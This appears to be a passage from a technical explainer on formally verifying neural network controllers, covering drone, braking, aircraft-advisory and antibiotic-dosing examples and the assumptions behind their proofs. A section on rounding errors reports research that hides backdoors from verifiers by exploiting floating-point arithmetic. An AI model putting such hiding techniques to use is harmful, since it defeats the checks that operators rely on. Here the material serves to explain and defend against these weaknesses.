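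Certified training has also worked on systems with more state variables. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller and a contraction metric together for a simulated drone with ten state variables: three for position, three for velocity, three angles and the thrust. Each network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

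The verifier has to show that every matrix whose entries lie within the computed ranges satisfies the contraction condition. A 10 × 10 matrix has 100 entries, so its ranges have 2^100 corners, or more than 10^30. A 1994 theorem shows that checking 2^10, or 1,024, of them is enough. Training started with a region 1% as wide as the final one and widened it each time the loss reached zero.

The final region is large, extending 10 m from the centre in each direction and allowing velocities of up to 5 m/s along each axis, tilts of up to 22.5 degrees and headings of up to 90 degrees either way. The guarantee applies only while a run stays inside this region, and Harapanahalli and colleagues didn't prove that runs stay there. In simulation, some runs left the region, although the controller brought them back.

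The paper gives a simple condition that rules this out. If every state within a distance R of the plan lies inside the region, a run that starts within R/√50 of the plan will stay inside the region and converge to the plan. For a drone that should hover level at the centre, the tightest limit is on tilt, so R is about 0.39 radians and R/√50 is about 0.056. Even if the drone's velocity, thrust and angles were exactly right, the condition would only cover starts within about 6 cm of the correct position. The true limit may be much wider, but it is difficult to compute. Harapanahalli and colleagues also put no limit on the controller's commands, so a real drone might be unable to carry them out.

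### Dividing the proof between the plant and the network

Another approach uses a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. It keeps the difficult reasoning about time separate from the network:

1. Prove that the plant stays safe for ever if the controller always chooses from a set of permitted actions.
2. Write this set as an open-loop rule for the network.
3. Use a neural network verifier to show that the network always follows the rule.

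The barrier function for the braking car gives such a rule, which requires the car to brake whenever d is less than v²/12 + v/2. At 22 m/s, the car must brake when d is below about 51.3 m. Coasting at 46 m therefore violates the rule, whereas the original specification allowed it even though it made the crash inevitable.

The original braking tree follows the new rule at all speeds up to 16 m/s, because at those speeds the rule never requires braking more than 29.3 m from the obstacle, and the tree already brakes from 30 m. The tree never speeds the car up, so a car that starts at 16 m/s or less with enough room to stop never hits the obstacle. The earlier set-based check proved this only for a small range of starting states. With the right specification, an open-loop check can prove safety for runs of any length.

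*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber et al., 2024) presents a general form of this method called VerSAILLE. It derives the network's specification from a safety proof in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Any network that meets the specification has the same safety guarantee for unlimited time.

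Teuber and colleagues' main test was a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes open-source networks that do this by choosing one of nine pieces of advice every second. Teuber and colleagues argue that earlier closed-loop tools could not provide the proof they wanted, because close to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable, a small over-approximation makes safe advice look unsafe. These tools would therefore have to leave out some states from which the aircraft could still escape.

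The verifier returned "safe" in two cases, after 21 and 17 minutes. In another, it found unsafe advice. The system had told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network then advised a descent at the same rate.

### A controller for antibiotic doses

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of this kind for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may fail to cure the infection. Every 12 hours, the network chooses a dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons.

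The model treats the body as a single container. A dose D raises the concentration after time t by

C(D, t) = D·ka / (Vd·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)),

where ka and ke describe how fast the body absorbs and removes the drug, and Vd is the volume it spreads through. The concentration from a dose rises to a peak and then falls.

For a single decision, the present concentration plus the peak from the new dose must not exceed the safe limit. For example, if the limit is 20 units and the present concentration is 12, the new dose may add at most 8 at its peak. The peak is proportional to the dose, so this rule is linear in the network's output, and the verifier Marabou can check it.

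The proof for unlimited time works by induction on the number of doses. Suppose the concentration is within the limit when the network chooses a dose. If doses are far enough apart, every earlier dose is already past its peak, so its contribution can only fall. The total therefore stays below the current concentration plus the new dose's peak, and the rule keeps that sum within the limit. The concentration is still within the limit at the next dose, so the argument repeats. Sirman and colleagues checked this proof in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. They wrote the rule once in Vehicle, the specification language mentioned earlier, and Vehicle translated it for both Marabou and Rocq.

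Rocq accepts Marabou's result about the network as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the whole proof. The paper's theorem also counts only the doses the network gives and leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, although the same argument would work if that amount were falling.

The rule sets only an upper limit, so a network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it without treating the infection. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients. The proof also assumes that ka, ke and Vd are correct and constant for each patient. If the kidneys start to fail during treatment, the body removes the drug more slowly than the model predicts, and the guarantee no longer applies.

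## What a proof covers and how it can mislead

Like the vancomycin proof, every "safe" verdict depends on assumptions, and a summary such as "this controller is verified" leaves them out.

| Assumption | How it can fail | A check that can expose the failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The specification describes what people want | The repaired braking tree obeys its rule and still crashes | Simulate whole runs that obey the rule and look for bad outcomes |
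| The plant model matches the real system | A wet road weakens the brakes | Compare recorded runs with the model's predictions |
| The system stays in the checked region | A car enters the road faster than the proof allows | Log the states that occur in use |
| The sensors are accurate, or their errors stay within a limit | Dirt on a lens makes the gap look longer | Compare the reading with a second sensor |
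| The network computes with exact numbers | Rounding changes an action near a boundary | Search for counterexamples on the deployed version |
| The verifier is correct | A bug produces a false "safe" | Run a second verifier, or check a proof certificate |
| The deployed code contains the verified network | An engineer retrains the network or swaps two inputs | Compare the files, and their outputs on the same inputs |

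These checks can show that an assumption is false, but passing them doesn't prove that it is true.

### Errors in the model and the specification

The original braking tree has been proved to avoid a crash for unlimited time at speeds up to 16 m/s, provided the car starts with enough room to stop. The proof assumes that the brakes slow the car by 6 m/s every second. If a wet road reduced this to 4 m/s, a car travelling at 16 m/s would need 16²/(2·4) = 32 m to stop, but the tree doesn't brake until the gap is 30 m or less. Every run that starts at this speed from more than 30 m away would then end in a crash at 4 to 9 m/s.

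A proof for every braking strength from 4 to 6 m/s² would hold on both roads, but only at speeds up to about 13.6 m/s. Testers can check a model by recording real runs and seeing whether the model allows each new state. For example, a model with full braking fixed at 6 m/s² predicts that a car braking fully from 16 m/s will slow to 13 m/s in half a second, so a measured speed of 14 m/s would show that the model doesn't fit.

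Some plants also include people. Sasaki and colleagues describe a problem from the 2026 ARCH-COMP contest in which networks tell a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot can respond to most of this advice with any of three accelerations. Some tools can't handle every choice, so the organisers allowed entrants to assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe under the first assumption and found a violation under the second. Even the second assumption may miss the worst run, because a response that seems safer at first could lead to worse advice later.

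The written description of this problem also has a units error. It lists advice to climb at "1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound, but the real advice is in feet per minute. Anyone who programmed the description literally would model a pilot who keeps accelerating and never reaches the advised speed. Checking the units would catch the error, but a verifier would analyse the wrong plant without detecting it.

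Translating an engineer's requirement into logic can also go wrong. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, describes a network that controls a cooling tower. Engineers wanted to know whether any input makes the network choose a fan speed in a given range. A verifier normally proves statements about all inputs, so the researchers gave it the opposite claim, that every input leads to a speed outside the range. A counterexample to this claim is the result the engineers wanted, but someone who saw only the word "violated" could easily conclude that the controller had failed.

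A verdict may cover less than the specification, or be reported inconsistently. CORA's proof for the cart-pole task is marked with the same tick as its other proofs, plus an asterisk because it covers a much smaller set of starting states than the task requires. For the attitude control task, immrax's verdict is "falsified" in the results table but verified in the text. Readers who rely on these results need the tool's settings and output as well as the table.

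### Verdicts that depend on timing

The same network can satisfy a specification in one model of time and violate it in another. In the contest's single pendulum task, the controller must bring the pendulum to within 1 radian of upright in half a second, then keep its angle between 0 and 1 for another half second.

| Model of time | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The network acts every 0.05 s and the pendulum moves continuously | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach prove the specification |
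| The network updates its action continuously | immrax finds a violation |
| The pendulum moves in jumps of one time step | Akinwande and colleagues mark the specification as false |

The run that immrax found starts at 1.175 radians, moving away from upright at 0.2 radians per second, and doesn't get below 1 radian in time. This doesn't contradict the three proofs, because they assume the network holds each action for 0.05 seconds. An engineer has to find out which timing matches the real controller.

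Assuming continuous feedback can also make a controller look safer than it is. Suppose a policy reads a position x and sets the velocity to −50·x. If it updates the velocity continuously, x shrinks to zero. But with an update only every 0.05 seconds, x changes by −50·x·0.05 = −2.5·x between updates, so the next position is −1.5·x. At each update, the position is on the opposite side of zero and 50% farther away.

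Replacing continuous motion with jumps introduces a different error. The usual method, forward Euler, assumes that each quantity keeps changing at its current rate until the next step. Suppose the pendulum starts where immrax's failing run does, and its velocity falls by a constant 2.3 radians per second every second. Its true angle after half a second is

1.175 + 0.2·0.5 − ½·2.3·0.5² = 0.9875,

which satisfies the specification. With ten Euler steps of 0.05 seconds, the computed angle is about 1.016, which violates it. Euler's method always uses the velocity from the start of each step, so the computed pendulum lags behind the real one.

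Akinwande and colleagues mark four contest specifications as false. The one for the aeroplane also fails with continuous motion, but CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the other three, which are for the pendulum and for two controllers of a cart on a spring, with continuous motion. A frictionless cart on a spring should keep swinging by the same amount. For the cart in this problem, Euler steps of half a second would make the swing about 12% larger at each step, and three times as large after ten. The computed cart could then miss a goal that the real one reaches.

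A proof that checks states only at the time steps can also miss violations between them, as in the aircraft proof that checked for collisions once a second. One remedy is to enlarge the unsafe set. With checks once a second, every moment is within half a second of a check. If two aircraft approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second, their separation can change by at most 1,200 feet in that time. The verifier can therefore rule out a separation below 500 feet at any moment by proving that the separation is at least 1,700 feet at every check. The tools that enclose all the motion between decisions don't need this margin.

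Real controllers also take time to compute an action. At 22 m/s, a car travels 2.2 m during a delay of a tenth of a second. Engineers can measure the longest delay on the actual hardware and include every delay up to that limit in the model.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers. The computer that runs it usually stores each number to about 7 or 16 significant digits and rounds after every operation. In the 7-digit format, storable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. A program that computes (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 therefore gets 0 instead of 1.

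In ordinary networks the errors are much smaller, but they can still change a decision near a boundary. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases in image classifiers. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that relies on mixed-integer programming, and followed three steps:

1. Take an image for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
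2. Use the verifier to find an allowed change that brings the network as close as possible to a wrong label.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels, staying within the allowed range, and keep those that help. Stop when the label changes.

Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of two collections on five standard ways of running the same network, which use the same weights but do the arithmetic differently. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. They found such images in 32 of the 64 cases for a fast method for graphics processors, and in 8 to 18 cases for each of the other four methods. They chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary proof is wrong.

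Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, so it gave no false proofs for them. Jia and Rinard then built a network to make CROWN give false proofs as well. It contains a neuron that is always barely off in exact arithmetic, but rounding can switch it on and change the label. They found adversarial inputs for this network on all five versions.

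In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) used rounding to hide a backdoor that the verifier missed completely, and they could add one to any network. Making very small changes to the weights defeats their attack, but they expect that others are possible. Such attacks matter most when a company buys a network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust.

A verifier that rounds its own calculations safely can still be wrong about the deployed network. Its bounds may be correct for the exact formula but fail on the real computer, which may add the numbers in a different order or store fewer digits. A malicious designer can exploit this by building a network that behaves as verified on most computers but gives different answers on particular hardware or software.

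One remedy Jia and Rinard discuss is for the verifier to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and to add enough margin to cover rounding in the deployed program. The resulting proof is valid only for the kinds of arithmetic it covers, so a faster library or a new chip may invalidate it. Exact arithmetic in the verifier is enough only if the deployed network also computes exactly. They also warn against proving a property for a change of 0.1 and then claiming it for 0.09999, since that margin may be too small.

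Another option is to restrict the network's values to whole multiples of a fixed step. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the computer's error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. Networks that use only integers avoid the problem in a similar way. When Jia and Rinard wrote, methods for verifying and training such networks were less developed than those for ordinary networks.

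A single decision tree only compares numbers, so it accumulates no rounding errors. An input can still take the wrong branch if an engineer converts the thresholds to a format with fewer digits. Ensembles add up leaf values, so rounding can change a close vote.

### Proofs that another program can check

An "unsafe" verdict is easy to check by running the network on the counterexample. A "safe" verdict has no such example, but a verifier can record the steps of its proof in a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

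The two-neuron network shows what a certificate contains. Suppose the verifier claims that y can never reach 2.6. If both neurons are on, the network's equations are

y − h1 − h2 = 0,
h1 − x1 − x2 = 0,
h2 − x1 + x2 = 0.

Adding the three equations gives y − 2·x1 = 0. But if y is at least 2.6 and x1 is at most 1, the left side is at least 0.6, so this case is impossible. The certificate only has to give the multiplier for each equation, here 1, 1 and 1. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The full certificate has one list of multipliers for each on/off case, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

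The verifier Marabou can produce these certificates, but its first checker was a C++ program whose own arithmetic involved rounding. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, wrote a new checker that calculates with as many digits as it needs. They wrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that a valid list of multipliers rules out a case. They also proved several facts about how the checker handles the cases, but had not yet proved the whole program correct.

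The new checker is more reliable than the original but doesn't scale as well. A certificate could replace the step in the vancomycin proof where the proof assistant accepts Marabou's answer without checking it. The certificate would not reveal an error in the drug model. It also describes the network in exact arithmetic, so it would not account for rounding in the deployed program.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

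Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for powerful AI systems in general. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that such a system should come with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

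The world model in this scheme has the same role as the plant model, but on a far larger scale. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a yes-or-no proof.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson answered in the same year that nobody can model the physical world well enough for such proofs to mean much, and that words like "harm" have no adequate mathematical definition. The vancomycin controller illustrates both objections. Its model treats the human body as one container, and its specification replaces harm with a limit on the drug's concentration. The drug could harm a patient with an allergy at a concentration far below that limit, while the controller still met its specification.

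One reply is that a model doesn't have to be complete if it allows a range of behaviour wide enough to include the real system's, such as braking strengths from 4 to 6. The designers can also restrict the AI system to a narrow task with measurable limits, and stop it when observations no longer fit the model. But a wider range makes proofs harder and policies more cautious, and sensors can reveal only errors that affect what they measure. AI tools may speed up the writing of models and proofs, but someone still has to check the models against the real world.

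Progress in 2026 has been on narrow tasks. The vancomycin controller has a small version of all three parts, and image generators with physically meaningful inputs let engineers state which lighting conditions a proof about a camera-based system covers. For these controllers, engineers can at least measure the plant and test the model. Dickson's objection is much harder to answer for a general-purpose system that acts through conversation, because it has no comparable equations of motion.

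### What safety standards ask for

Safety standards have only begun to address neural networks. Fink and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the safety standard for industries such as chemical processing, does not cover their use in systems that protect a plant from accidents. They list three newer documents that address machine learning: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 on AI and functional safety. All three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems.

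The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that their data represent those conditions. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft.

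According to Fink and colleagues, the three ISO documents recommend dividing the work of writing a specification. A safety engineer first identifies a danger, such as overheating. A control engineer turns this into a limit, such as a temperature of at most 60°C, and a specialist in formal methods writes the limit in a form that a verifier can read. They usually have to repeat the process several times. Each translation can lose part of the original safety concern. For example, the formal rule may limit the temperature at the sensor even though the hottest part of the equipment is elsewhere.

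### Combining proofs, tests and monitors

In the process Fink and colleagues describe, engineers keep monitoring a controller after a successful proof. A runtime monitor is a program that checks the proof's assumptions while the system is in use, for instance that the state is inside the verified region and that two sensors agree. If an assumption fails, the monitor can switch to a simpler backup controller or stop the system.

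Like an override, a monitor has to act early enough. On the wet road, it could detect after half a second of braking that the car is slowing too little, but by then a crash is unavoidable. A monitor that detects rain and lowers the speed limit in advance could prevent the crash.

A safety argument, often called a safety case, sets out why a system is safe enough and what evidence supports each step. For a car with a verified controller, it might run as follows:

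1. A proof shows that the car doesn't crash while the assumptions hold.
2. In 30,000 ordinary test trips, no assumption fails. By the 3/N rule, the assumptions then fail on at most one trip in 10,000, with 95% confidence.
3. In further tests, engineers deliberately break the assumptions, and these tests support a limit of 10% on how often the monitor reacts too late.

Together these steps limit the crash rate to about one trip in 100,000. Testing alone would require about 300,000 crash-free trips to support the same limit. The calculation assumes that the deliberate failures resemble the real ones and that the testers can detect every broken assumption. If they test the monitor only with rain, the 10% limit may not hold for ice. The overall confidence is below 95% unless the 10% limit is certain.

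An error in the specification can go undetected throughout this process if the tests and the monitor use the same rule as the proof. To catch an error like the one in the braking tree's rule, testers have to count collisions as well as violations of the rule.
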